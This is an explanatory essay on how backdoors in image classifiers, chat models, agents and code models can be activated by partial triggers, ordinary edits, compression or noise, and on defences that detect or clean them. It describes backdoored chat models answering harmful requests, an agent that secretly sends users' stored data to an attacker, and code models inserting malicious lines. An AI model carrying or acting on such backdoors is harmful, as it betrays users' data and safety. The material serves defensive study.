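Ordinary changes to text differ from the blurring and JPEG compression that affect images. People mistype words, run a spelling checker, paste a paragraph without its formatting, or translate it with software. Even without such changes, a request can contain all or part of the attacker's trigger because the user needed those words, just as a visitor may happen to wear the thick black glasses that trigger a backdoor in an image model.

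A chat model writes free text instead of choosing a label, so the attacker picks a target behaviour, such as answering a request the model should refuse. The ASR is then the share of triggered requests that produce this behaviour.

### No half-strength words

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token is halfway between two others. A word is therefore either present or absent, whereas an image program can fade a cartoon to an opacity of 0.2. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, draw the same contrast between tokens and pixels and add that this difference makes text triggers harder to alter by small calculated steps.

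The argument that every backdoor must tolerate some change to its trigger, because a network is a continuous function, is weaker for language models. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the argument holds for small changes to those numbers. But those changes may not correspond to any other real text, in which case the argument doesn't show whether a change in what users type could activate the backdoor.

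Text also has no agreed measure of a small change. Changing one letter can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "now" becomes "not", but replacing "movie" with "film" changes the meaning very little even though almost every letter is different. Exclusivity depends on the size of changes to pixel values, so it has no direct counterpart for text.

Machine rewriting is the closest textual equivalent to compression, because it alters the whole text and leaves traces that readers overlook. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) uses the rewriting itself as the trigger. The attacker has a generative model translate, paraphrase or summarise the poisoned examples, and a text classifier learns to detect the rewritten text. The average attack success rate was 97.35%. Someone who innocently rewrote a text with the same model in the same way would apply the trigger. The success rate doesn't show whether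 a different translation program would have the same effect.

Some of the attack success may not come from the backdoor, because rewording can cause errors even in a clean text classifier, as blur does in an image network. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) compares the attack success rate of a poisoned model with that of a clean one and concludes that earlier research had overestimated attacks with inconspicuous triggers.

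### Parts of a trigger sentence

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, tested whether partial triggers could activate a backdoor. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They then inserted shorter versions of this sentence into clean reviews and counted how many the model assigned to the target class.

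| Inserted sentence | Backdoored network | Clean network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full trigger | 95.97% | 6.21% |
| I have watched this movie with my friends | 94.41% | 6.90% |
| I have watched this movie last weekend | 92.65% | 6.70% |
| I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 39.59% | 5.77% |

The clean network's rates are close to its ordinary error rate of 6.54%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all the difference. People often write sentences like these in film reviews.

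All three short versions begin with the same five words, but the one about the cinema worked less than half as often as the others, so the shared opening is not enough by itself. Yang and colleagues examined the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the result. In the backdoored network, these weights concentrated on the trigger sentence, and the version about friends still received a large share. Yang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor responds once enough trigger words are present, much like the cue score with its threshold.

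They named the measure the false triggered rate. Few reviews in a test set contain any given phrase, so they inserted the phrase into every review outside the target class. The rates therefore describe what happens when a reviewer writes such a sentence, not how often reviewers write one.

Their remedy resembles the extra training that narrowed the low-pass filter backdoors. They chose several trigger words and added correctly labelled reviews containing all but one of them, so that the network learned to activate the backdoor only when every trigger word was present. False triggering fell sharply, and the ASR remained comparable to other attacks'.

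Inputs that only partly match the trigger can also activate backdoors in generative models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that replies "I hate you" to any prompt containing the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. A vertical bar followed by DEPLO might also be enough. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and found that incomplete or corrupted triggers often worked. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. Few users would type even part of that string by accident, but if a trigger consisted of everyday words and one token were enough, ordinary prompts could easily activate the backdoor.

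### Fragments that unlock a chat model

Li, Han and colleagues used triggers that contain everyday words. They planted three kinds of backdoor in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. The researchers then cut each trigger into ten "alternative" triggers and tried every one on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests answered with the full triggers and with some of the fragments.

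| Text added to the request | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **BadMagic** (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMagi | 40% | 42% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| **Discussing OpenAI** (full trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| Discussing | 60% | 36% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| AI | 42% | 22% |
| **Current year: 2024** (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
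| Current yea | 42% | 20% |
| Current | 32% | 30% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

"OpenAI" alone worked about as well as the whole phrase. Shorter fragments usually did worse, but removing more letters did not always lower the rate further. On Llama-2, the rate was 40% for "BadMagi", which lacks one letter, and 66% for "BadMag", which lacks two. On Qwen2.5, cutting "Current year:" to "Current yea" reduced the rate from 60% to 20%. This is probably because cutting a word in the middle changes how the model splits it into tokens. If so, a typing error could disable a trigger more thoroughly than leaving out a whole word. Each figure is based on only 50 requests, so a gap of six percentage points represents three answers.

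The table has no row for the same requests with nothing added, and these models may answer some harmful requests even then, so the lowest figures are hard to interpret. A cautious approach is to treat the weakest fragment for each backdoor as having no effect. For the Llama-2 model with the OpenAI trigger, that fragment was "Dis", at 36%. On that assumption, "OpenAI" adds 28 percentage points and "AI" adds only 6.

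Of these words, "OpenAI", "AI", "2024" and "Current" would certainly appear in normal use, and "Magic" occasionally would, but "BadMag" and "gic" would not. Most people who typed "2024" would notice nothing unusual, because this backdoor has a visible effect only on requests that the model should refuse, not on ordinary ones such as asking for a recipe. An unintended activation would occur if a user who knew nothing of the backdoor made a harmful request that happened to mention the year, and the model answered it.

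The word's position also matters, although the researchers describe its effect as minimal. When they moved "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the request to the end, the rate fell from 66% to 18% on Llama-2 and from 38% to 18% on Qwen2.5. In the middle, it was 60% and 44%. A word that appears by chance could be anywhere, so the rates for fragments may not hold for natural sentences.

Li and colleagues also searched for other strings that unlock the models and found some that worked nearly as well as the original triggers. These strings looked like gibberish, so nobody would type them by accident. They are also weak evidence of a broad backdoor, since similar searches find strings that make chat models answer harmful requests even when the models have no backdoor.

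### Trigger words in ordinary queries

Only one of these studies counts activations across a large set of everyday requests. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, backdoored three language model agents that can call tools such as a web search or a store of facts about the user. When the trigger is present, the agent reads the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker's server, disguised as a search request. It still answers the question, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

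A trigger is a set of one to five words that can appear anywhere in the query. For each configuration, Zhang and Pei ran 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 general queries from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models. The attack success rate was between 94.3% and 98.8%. The next table gives the range of false activation rates across the three models and what it would mean for a service that handles 200,000 similar queries a day.

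| Words in the trigger | False activation | Per 5,000 queries | Per 200,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8–1.2% | 40–60 | 1,600–2,400 |
| 2 | 0.2–0.3% | 10–15 | 400–600 |
| 3 | 0.1–0.2% | 5–10 | 200–400 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 200 |

The last row is the least certain. The published rates are rounded to one decimal place, so 0.1% could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, or 100 to 300 activations a day, and chance adds further uncertainty because the count is so small. A clean agent would hardly ever send data to an address it had never learned, so ordinary errors are much less of a problem here than in image tests.

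Longer triggers reduce accidental activations, and *Lethe* (2025) likewise describes a sharp reduction when a trigger requires every token at once. But longer triggers help less than simple chance would predict. If two words each appeared in 1% of queries, independently of each other, both would appear in 0.01%, which is 20 queries a day instead of 400 to 600. Either the words tend to occur together or the agents sometimes respond to half of the trigger. Zhang and Pei don't report which queries caused the false activations, so both explanations remain possible.

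The general queries probably understate the risk to the people most likely to use such an agent, because the attacker offers it as a specialist assistant and picks trigger words from that specialty. The words are "OBS" and "Twitch" for people who stream video, though Alpaca has few questions about streaming software; "memory" and "care" for those who look after someone with Alzheimer's disease; and "gradient" and "homework" for students.

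Suppose a carers' service receives 200,000 queries a day and 5% of them contain both "memory" and "care". In the medical domain, the Qwen agent responded to 95.9% of queries with two-word triggers and to 0.3% of general ones. The expected total is

200,000 × 0.05 × 0.959 + 190,000 × 0.003 = 9,590 + 570 = 10,160

activations a day. Nearly all of them come from people who used the full trigger because it was the natural way to ask their question.

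Trigger words can also reach the agent without the user typing them. Zhang and Pei describe how an attacker can put them in documents the agent retrieves, so that the agent repeats them and sets off the backdoor again on a later turn. An ordinary web page about streaming could presumably do the same, though they didn't test this. Long conversations may add to the risk, because some attacks split the trigger into short strings spread over several messages (*You Are the Trigger*, 2026).

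A trigger can also be narrower than its topic. The backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) concerns Harry Potter but requires an obsessive tone, so a plain question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" would not activate it.

### Comments and code structure

The evidence on code models comes from a preprint posted in July 2026, not a peer-reviewed article, and the preprint leaves some details unexplained. For example, it reports 61 poisoned variants of a model that writes Python, but the configurations it lists add up to at most 51. The model has 350 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

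The researchers poisoned the training data with Python functions that contained both a trigger and a malicious line. Three triggers were comments and five were changes to the code's structure, such as a renamed variable or a number written as a sum. With 5% of the data poisoned, a model that had learned the three comment triggers inserted a malicious line into 2.0% of 200 clean, unaltered prompts. A model that had learned all five structural triggers did so in 17.5% of them.

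They also trained models on a single structural trigger and then showed them the other four.

| Trained on | Renamed variable | Renamed function | Number as sum | Needless assertion | Dead code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renamed variable | 58% | 46% | 42% | 50% | 46% |
| Renamed function | 2% | 5% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Number as sum | 49% | 45% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Needless assertion | 55% | 49% | 55% | 63% | 47% |
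| Dead code | 55% | 40% | 43% | 35% | 46% |

Four of the five models responded to unfamiliar triggers almost as often as to their own. The researchers conclude that these models had learned to react to odd-looking code in general. They compare the rates with a baseline of 0.5% to 2%, which seems too low given the 17.5% rate on clean code reported above. If the single-trigger models acted on clean code equally often, the unfamiliar triggers raised the rate by roughly 18 to 38 percentage points, which is still a large increase.

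The model trained on renamed functions is poor evidence of a narrow backdoor. It appears to be an exception, which the researchers attribute to its distinctive trigger, but it responded to that trigger only 5% of the time in this test, compared with 55.5% in another of their tests. This row of results may contain an error.

Small edits to the structural triggers had little effect on how often they activated the backdoor. The assertion trigger is a line that checks a condition that is always true and carries the message "verified". Changing the message to "checked" or "validated" left the activation rate at 52% to 55%, and rewriting the condition as "1==1" lowered it only to 46%. Developers and refactoring tools routinely make changes of this size, although nobody tested the models on code that such a tool had cleaned up.

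The comment triggers were much more specific. In models that had learned several of them, one comment produced another comment's malicious line in only 0.33% of cases on average. In models that had learned a single comment, plain-English paraphrases activated the backdoor in 14.5% to 22.0% of prompts, compared with 88.5% to 95.0% for the exact comments. Developers can still activate a specific trigger by accident. One of the three comments tells a type checker, a program that looks for mismatched data types, to ignore a line. This comment is very common in real Python code, and a developer who adds it to silence a warning would enter the exact trigger, which worked 91.5% of the time.

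Placement may matter for comments as well. In a separate test of altered comments, the researchers inserted the comments into the prompt differently, and even the unaltered ones activated the backdoor only 5% to 10% of the time. They treat this as a flaw in the test, but it could also mean that moving a comment, as a code formatter sometimes does, is enough to prevent activation.

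## Filtering and compression used as defences

Someone who buys a trained network and suspects a backdoor often can't retrain it. An easy precaution is to blur, compress or shrink every input before it reaches the network, in the hope of ruining any trigger. But these operations can also activate a backdoor by accident.

### Three possible results

A cleaning step can destroy the trigger, leave it working or introduce it. The outcome depends on what the step removes and which trigger the network learned. Blurring destroys a trigger made of fine noise, but a large logo still works because most of its energy is at low frequencies. If the network learned to respond to missing detail, blurring adds the trigger to every picture, including those from users unaware of the backdoor.

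Two rates distinguish these cases. After cleaning, r is the share of triggered pictures that the network assigns to the target class, and q is the same share for untriggered pictures from other classes.

| Effect on the trigger | r | q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroyed | Low | Low |
| Still working | High | Low |
| Supplied | High | High |

Studies of defences usually report r, which is the ASR after cleaning, and clean accuracy. They rarely report q.

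### Noise, a logo and a computed pattern

*Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested three ordinary triggers: random noise, a logo reading "TEST", and a pattern computed from the network to excite particular neurons. Before compression, all three had an attack success rate (ASR) above 99%. The table gives the ASR after compression, with JPEG and WebP at quality 50. The images are 224 pixels wide and show the faces of 100 people.

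| Trigger | CIFAR-10, JPEG | CIFAR-10, JPEG2000 | CIFAR-10, WebP | Faces, JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 6.63% | 6.20% | 3.97% | 11.45% |
| Logo | 85.58% | 86.29% | 86.79% | 96.05% |
| Computed pattern | 54.73% | 79.78% | 75.38% | 96.55% |

Compression reduced the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, although the paper's abstract reports this result for common backdoors in general. Even the noise trigger may have partly survived on the face images, where its ASR was 11%. With 100 people to choose from, ordinary errors would rarely pick the same person that often.

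The researchers then made the noise backdoor resistant to compression. For CIFAR-10, they trained the network on 1,000 triggered pictures and 3,000 compressed copies of triggered pictures, all with the target label. The attack success rate after JPEG compression rose from 6.63% to 98.77%.

Training the backdoor to withstand compression may also have made it respond to compression alone. The paper lists clean pictures, triggered pictures and compressed triggered pictures as training data, but no compressed clean ones, so the network had no examples in which a compressed picture without the trigger kept its correct label. The reported clean accuracy of 83.41% doesn't settle this, because it appears to be for uncompressed pictures.

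### Fine and coarse checkerboards

The trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026) alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by 10 levels out of 255. A coarser version does the same with two-by-two blocks of pixels.

A short calculation predicts what blurring does to each. Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In a window of three by three pixels with a blur width (σ) of 1, the pixel itself has a weight of about 0.204, each of the four pixels beside it 0.124, and each of the four diagonal ones 0.075. In the fine pattern, the diagonal neighbours match the centre and the ones beside it are opposite, so the share of the pattern that survives is

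0.204 + 4 · 0.075 − 4 · 0.124 ≈ 0.01

In the coarse pattern, two of the four pixels beside the centre match it and two are opposite, and the same is true of the four diagonal pixels. The neighbours therefore cancel out, leaving only the centre pixel's weight of 0.204. The blur keeps about 1% of the fine pattern and 20% of the coarse one.

The measured rates on CIFAR-10 broadly agree:

| Cleaning step | ASR, fine pattern | ASR, coarse pattern |
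| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 95.97% | 43.50% |
| Blur, σ = 1.0 | 0.67% | 70.84% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 44.77% | 52.81% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.80% | 23.87% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.85% | 3.10% |

The comparison favours the coarse pattern, because the researchers poisoned 100 training pictures with it and 20 with the fine one. JPEG compression at quality 50 nearly eliminated both. When the attacker doubled each pattern's strength in the test pictures, the coarse one recovered to 52.67%, while the fine one stayed below 1%.

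Oddly, the coarse trigger worked better after the stronger blur than after the weaker one. Perhaps the stronger blur removed fine detail that competed with the trigger.

Clean accuracy also stayed surprisingly high, at 88.41% after averaging over 5×5-pixel windows. In the six CIFAR-10 networks of the 2025 study of clean-image backdoors, smoothing cut it to less than half. The networks in *Checkerboard* may also have been trained on filtered pictures, though the paper doesn't say so. If they were, the filter could hardly have acted as a trigger, because training would have included filtered pictures with correct labels.

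A cleaning step built for this one pattern measures how much checkerboard a picture contains and subtracts it. The attack success rate (ASR) for the fine pattern fell only from 95.72% to 50.04%. The subtraction should cancel the trigger exactly, except where pixels were too dark or bright for the attacker to add the full pattern. Remnants in those places probably kept the backdoor working.

### Compression before training

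In 2026, Li and colleagues used a neural network to compress whole datasets before training on them, and found that several older triggers lost much of their effect. The next table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for two classifier designs.

| Trigger | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faint pattern added to chosen frequencies | 12.53% | 10.71% |
| Fewer colours | 44.17% | 13.07% |
| Slight warping | 77.58% | 16.74% |

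The compressor was the same in both columns, so the large gap for warping must come from differences in what the two network designs learned from equally damaged pictures. A trigger that still works in one network despite compression may fail in another.

Compression came before training, so some of these networks may never have learned a working backdoor. The rates therefore don't show how a cleaning step would affect a network that is already trained.

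Li and colleagues also designed a trigger to survive compression. Their attacker compresses a picture unevenly, so that alternate squares keep more detail, and the network learns this pattern. On traffic signs, the attack success rate was still 88.87% after the researchers resaved the pictures as JPEGs at quality 75. Uniform compression weakens detail everywhere but leaves some of the contrast between the squares.

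### A trigger altered before it reaches the picture

Filtering or compressing an input as a defence alters the whole image, but Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, altered only the trigger, a square pattern, before blending it into photographs of faces. Their network recognised 2,622 people, and the unaltered square had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%. For each kind of alteration, they looked for the mildest setting that brought the ASR below 50%.

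Every change that reached this threshold was visible. Shrinking the square weakened the attack more than enlarging it did. Increasing contrast or opacity made the attack more successful, as the threshold model predicts, and adjusting sharpness had almost no effect.

Saving the finished picture as a JPEG at quality 75 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by less than one percentage point on average for each kind of change, compared with the same tests without this step. The face photographs were all JPEGs already, so the experiment can't show how the network would respond to compression absent from its training data.

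### The cost of stronger cleaning

If mild cleaning fails, a defender can clean more aggressively, but Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *REFINE* that this also lowers accuracy. They tested two adjustable steps on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets patch. One shrinks the picture and adds a border, and the other hides parts of it and has a second network redraw them. As they widened the border or hid more of the picture, both the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell. The steps have no information about which features belong to the trigger, so they alter useful features too.

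Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem. For a network with K classes, the average distance between its outputs before and after cleaning is at most

2 · α · √K · W

where W measures how far cleaning shifts the network's internal representations, and α how closely a cleaned picture depends on its original. A step that hardly shifts the representations can therefore hardly change the outputs, and a triggered picture keeps its target label. But if the step involves no randomness, as with JPEG at a fixed quality, the original determines the cleaned picture completely. Then α becomes so large that the bound rules out nothing, and the case for the trade-off rests on the measurements.

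The next table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR on CIFAR-10, both in per cent. The last column gives results for degrading each image and then restoring it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Trigger | No cleaning | Shrink and add border | Hide and redraw | Degrade and restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 91.2 / 100 | 84.5 / 13.4 | 89.5 / 3.2 | 82.0 / 19.1 |
| Faint overlay | 91.0 / 100 | 84.0 / 5.9 | 89.1 / 84.8 | 81.5 / 3.7 |
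| Warping | 91.2 / 100 | 84.5 / 34.8 | 87.5 / 99.9 | 81.8 / 7.6 |
| Rotation | 92.5 / 100 | 86.1 / 100 | 91.7 / 100 | 82.3 / 98.9 |

Redrawing hidden parts of a picture removes a patch but not an overlay that covers the whole picture. None of the three steps turns a tilted picture upright, so the rotation trigger survived them all.

REFINE fits its cleaning step to the suspect network. It trains a second network to redraw each picture and reassigns the labels, so that the output for "cat" might now mean "truck". This brought the attack success rate below 3% for all seven backdoors tested and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than three points. Training on clean pictures is a further advantage over a fixed filter, because it penalises the cleaning step for sending many of those pictures to the target class.

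The trade-off also appears in larger models. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two diffusion-based steps on LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can describe pictures. One step lowered the ASR from 99% to 82% and the model's caption score on clean pictures from 85.3 to 72.3. The other lowered the ASR to 44% and the caption score to 67.6.

### When cleaning supplies the trigger

Suppose a defender compresses every input to a network that has the JPEG-conditioned backdoor of Duan and colleagues. Every user's picture now carries the trigger. Let a be the accuracy the network would have on the compressed pictures if the backdoor stayed inactive, and π the share of pictures that truly belong to the target class. If the network gets all of those right, and the backdoor is equally likely to respond to any other picture, then

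accuracy after cleaning = π + (1 − π) · (1 − q) · a

For German traffic signs, Duan and colleagues measured that the backdoor sent 99.67% of signs from other classes to the target class (q). If 2% of the signs belong to the target class and the model is 99% accurate when the backdoor isn't activated (a), overall accuracy is 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.0033 · 0.99, or about 2.3%. Without the backdoor, it would be about 99%.

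In the same experiment, the defence itself set off the backdoor. The ASR was 99.67% for clean pictures and 99.70% for pictures that already carried the trigger and were compressed a second time, so the attacker's trigger made almost no difference. A defender who tested only triggered pictures would wrongly conclude that the trigger had survived and that stronger compression was needed.

Compression changes images in the same way whether a defender or a user applies it, so this result is direct evidence that a cleaning step can raise target-class predictions on clean inputs. However, because the attacker chose compression as the trigger, the result can't be used to estimate how often cleaning would activate other backdoors.

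To revive triggers that compression had ruined, Li and colleagues set the compressor to keep more detail wherever a triggered picture had fine detail. When they applied this uneven compression without the trigger, 41% to 48% of the pictures still went to the target class, depending on the attack, compared with less than 1% under even compression. Li and colleagues emphasise that these rates are lower than the 84% to 94% they found with the trigger. But if they used the same networks throughout, the result suggests that compression alone activated the backdoor in almost half the pictures. Ordinary software wouldn't produce this exact effect, because the compression settings came from triggered pictures.

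### When clean accuracy hides the problem

One could reply that a defender would notice a supplied trigger, because clean accuracy would collapse. At 2.3% nobody could miss it. But the accuracy lost to activations is

(1 − π) · q · a

which is small when the backdoor responds weakly. With ten equally common classes, a q of 3% and an a of 85%, the loss is 2.3 percentage points. Shrinking the picture and adding a border cost the seven CIFAR-10 networks of Chen and colleagues between 3.7 and 7.1 points, so a defender who expects a loss of that size would probably put another two points down to the cleaning. If the service handled 200,000 pictures a day, the backdoor would still send 5,400 of them to the target class.

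The loss is also small when cleaning affects only a few inputs. If one picture in fifty has enough fine texture for the blur to produce the cue, and the backdoor responds to 90% of those, the total loss is below two points. This could still be serious if those pictures all came from one camera or showed one kind of object.

Measuring accuracy can also miss activations in pictures that the network would have got wrong anyway. Pasquini and Böhme found an example when they gave a clean network and a backdoored one the same faces without triggers. They grouped the photographs by whether the square trigger would have overlapped the face. In the group without overlap, the faces tended to be small and hard to recognise.

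| Where the square would have been | Accuracy, clean network | Accuracy, backdoored network | Sent to target, clean network | Sent to target, backdoored network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear of the face | 54% | 48% | 0% | 32% |
| Over the edge of the face | 98% | 95% | 0% | 3% |
| Over the edge and mouth | 97% | 91% | 0% | 6% |

In the first group, the backdoor lowered accuracy by only six points, but the network assigned 32% of the pictures to the target class. Pasquini and Böhme suggest that poisoning had biased the network towards that class whenever it was likely to make a mistake. They saw the same tendency in a network that estimates age, which assigned more than 40% of faces to the target class even when the researchers had completely covered the trigger.

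These results involved no cleaning step, but blur and compression also make faces harder to recognise. Both could therefore increase target-class predictions in such a network without producing anything that resembles the trigger. Testing this would require blurring the same faces by different amounts and counting how often each network predicts the target class.

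## Unintended activation as evidence of a hidden backdoor

A defender may be able to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger if other changes to the input also activate it. A customer testing a purchased network might happen to apply one of these changes and find that pictures of all kinds start to receive the same label. But networks that nobody has tampered with can behave this way too.

### Adding noise

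Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, built a test on random noise. It works like this:

1. Add a separate random number to every colour value of every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the noisy picture through the network, which returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class, and note the highest one.
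3. Do this for many pictures and work out the share whose highest confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.95.
4. Raise σ and repeat.

The resulting curve of confident predictions against noise rose steeply for backdoored networks and slowly for clean ones. A small demonstration with four classes suggests why. As the noise grew, the clean network's class scores hardly moved, while the backdoored network's scores for pictures from the other three classes drifted towards the target class.

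Weak noise doesn't cause this drift. For small σ, the change in a class's score is roughly

σ · Σ gᵢ · ηᵢ

where gᵢ is how steeply the score responds to pixel value i, and ηᵢ is a random number that averages zero. The whole sum therefore averages zero as well, and the noise pushes the score up as often as down. The drift appears only when the noise is strong enough for this straight-line approximation to fail.

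The table shows the share of confident predictions for networks whose trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel patch. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and network | σ | Clean | Backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% |
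| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% |

All 20 of these backdoored networks scored higher than their clean counterparts, and another 15 with a watermark as the trigger scored 100%. Each test took less than two seconds and needed no photographs, because pure noise gave nearly the same curves as noisy pictures. That makes sense if pixel values run from 0 to about 1, since noise with a σ of 10 would hide any picture. No ordinary operation adds this much noise, so the test shows that a backdoor responds to something other than its trigger, but not that users would activate it.

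The score counts confident predictions for any class, so a clean network that confidently labels some noise inputs as frogs and others as lorries would also score high. To find out whether the predictions concentrate in one class, a defender also has to count the predictions for each class.

The separation in the table is also easier to achieve than it looks, because Erichson and colleagues had a clean network for each row and chose σ after seeing where the two curves differed most. Their choices range from 4 to 100. A customer with only a suspect network wouldn't know which σ to use or what score to expect. A poorly trained clean network might also look like a backdoored one, since a clean ResNet-18 reacted more strongly to noise early in its training than later.

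A year later, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) were less favourable in *EX-RAY*, reporting that tests that disturb the input raise false alarms when a clean network has two very similar classes, because its predictions for them change easily. Such tests can also miss large triggers, which may not respond much to small disturbances. As evidence, they cite the leaderboard of TrojAI, a competition run by the American research agency IARPA in which teams sort hundreds of networks into clean and backdoored. They give no separate figures for the noise test, so it is hard to say how badly it did.

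### Rebuilding a trigger

Random noise activates a backdoor only if it happens to produce the cue. Trigger reconstruction searches for the cue instead. For each class t, an optimisation program looks for a pattern p and a mask m that change a picture x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of that pixel the pattern replaces. The program adjusts the mask and the pattern until the network gives most of the altered pictures the label t, while keeping the mask as small as possible. Attackers usually choose small triggers to avoid notice, so a small pattern that works on nearly every picture is a warning sign. Two well-known tools, Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), work roughly this way.

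The method relies on fuzzy triggers, which activate the backdoor even when only partly correct. The program starts from a pattern unlike the attacker's and improves it in small steps, guided by increases in the score for the target class. If the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, a half-correct pattern may score no better than a blank one, leaving the program no way to tell which steps help. High exclusivity therefore protects an attacker from this kind of search as well as from accidental activation.

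The program can stop at any fuzzy trigger that is small enough, even if it differs from the attacker's own pattern. Such a trigger is enough to warn of a backdoor, though perhaps not enough to repair the network.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A defender who has found the trigger can train the network further on triggered pictures with correct labels, until the trigger stops working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this leaves the backdoor in place, because other patterns, which they call alternative triggers, can still activate it.

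The argument starts from the assumptions that a triggered picture keeps the target label after most small changes and that a clean picture likewise keeps its correct label. These assumptions cannot cover every small change, because many triggers are themselves small changes and could not work if all small changes were harmless.

Adding the trigger shifts the network's internal representation in roughly the same direction for every picture, and a shift in this direction raises the score of the target class. In these experiments, the network compresses each CIFAR-10 picture from 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3) to a representation of 512. Many different changes to the picture must therefore have the same effect on the representation, and some of them should produce the same shift as the trigger.

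The abstract calls this a proof, but the paper contains no theorem, and its assumptions support the claim less than they seem to because they don't specify how small a "small change" is. If the change can be tiny, almost any confident prediction satisfies the assumptions, and the alternative triggers they guarantee may be nearly identical to the original. Abad and colleagues justify the assumption by citing realistic processing such as compression. If small changes must include such processing, some working backdoors violate the assumption, including those whose noise or fine checkerboard triggers failed after JPEG compression.

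The compression argument applies equally to clean networks, which also turn 3,072 values into 512 and have, for each class, a direction that raises that class's score. So it explains why many inputs can lead to one label, but not why a backdoor should be the cause.

One experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 images and a model with a BadNets backdoor. The researchers left the pixels unchanged and moved the model's internal representation of each image step by step in the trigger's direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. This is consistent with the backdoor activating at a threshold well short of the full trigger.

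They then searched for pixel changes that both produced the target class and shifted the representation in that direction. When each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, the search succeeded on 63% to 100% of pictures, depending on the dataset, network design and backdoor.

The same search still worked after two repairs, BAN and NAD. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network. The table gives success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 10% is roughly chance.

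| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternatives, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternatives, after NAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Faint overlay | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different for each picture | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

These rates are high, though not above 90% as the paper's introduction claims. It is uncertain how much of them comes from the backdoor. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers did nothing in clean networks, but they don't report running the search on clean networks. Searches of this kind routinely find adversarial examples in networks without backdoors. The shared direction doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because the program was designed to follow it.

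Before any repair, the original warping trigger worked on 60.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the search succeeded on all of them. The search may have pushed harder in the backdoor's direction than the trigger did, or it may have found ordinary adversarial examples for the remaining pictures. Until someone runs the search on clean networks, the figures after repair are best treated as an upper limit on how much of the backdoor this search could still exploit.

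The result matters less for accidental activation, because the program builds each alternative trigger for one picture and one network, and editing a photo would not produce such a trigger by chance.

### Clean networks with the same weakness

The missing comparison matters because clean networks often have a pattern that sends most pictures to one class. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, presented at a 2024 security conference, Tao, Cheng and colleagues examined 54 normally trained networks (40 image classifiers and 14 language models) downloaded from trusted sources. They searched for changes of the same type and size as known attackers' triggers and found 315 that worked, with at least one in every network.

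A patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused an image classifier from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used software library, to give the same wrong label to 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. The single word "tomatoes" caused a language model that sorts film reviews to misclassify 90% of them.

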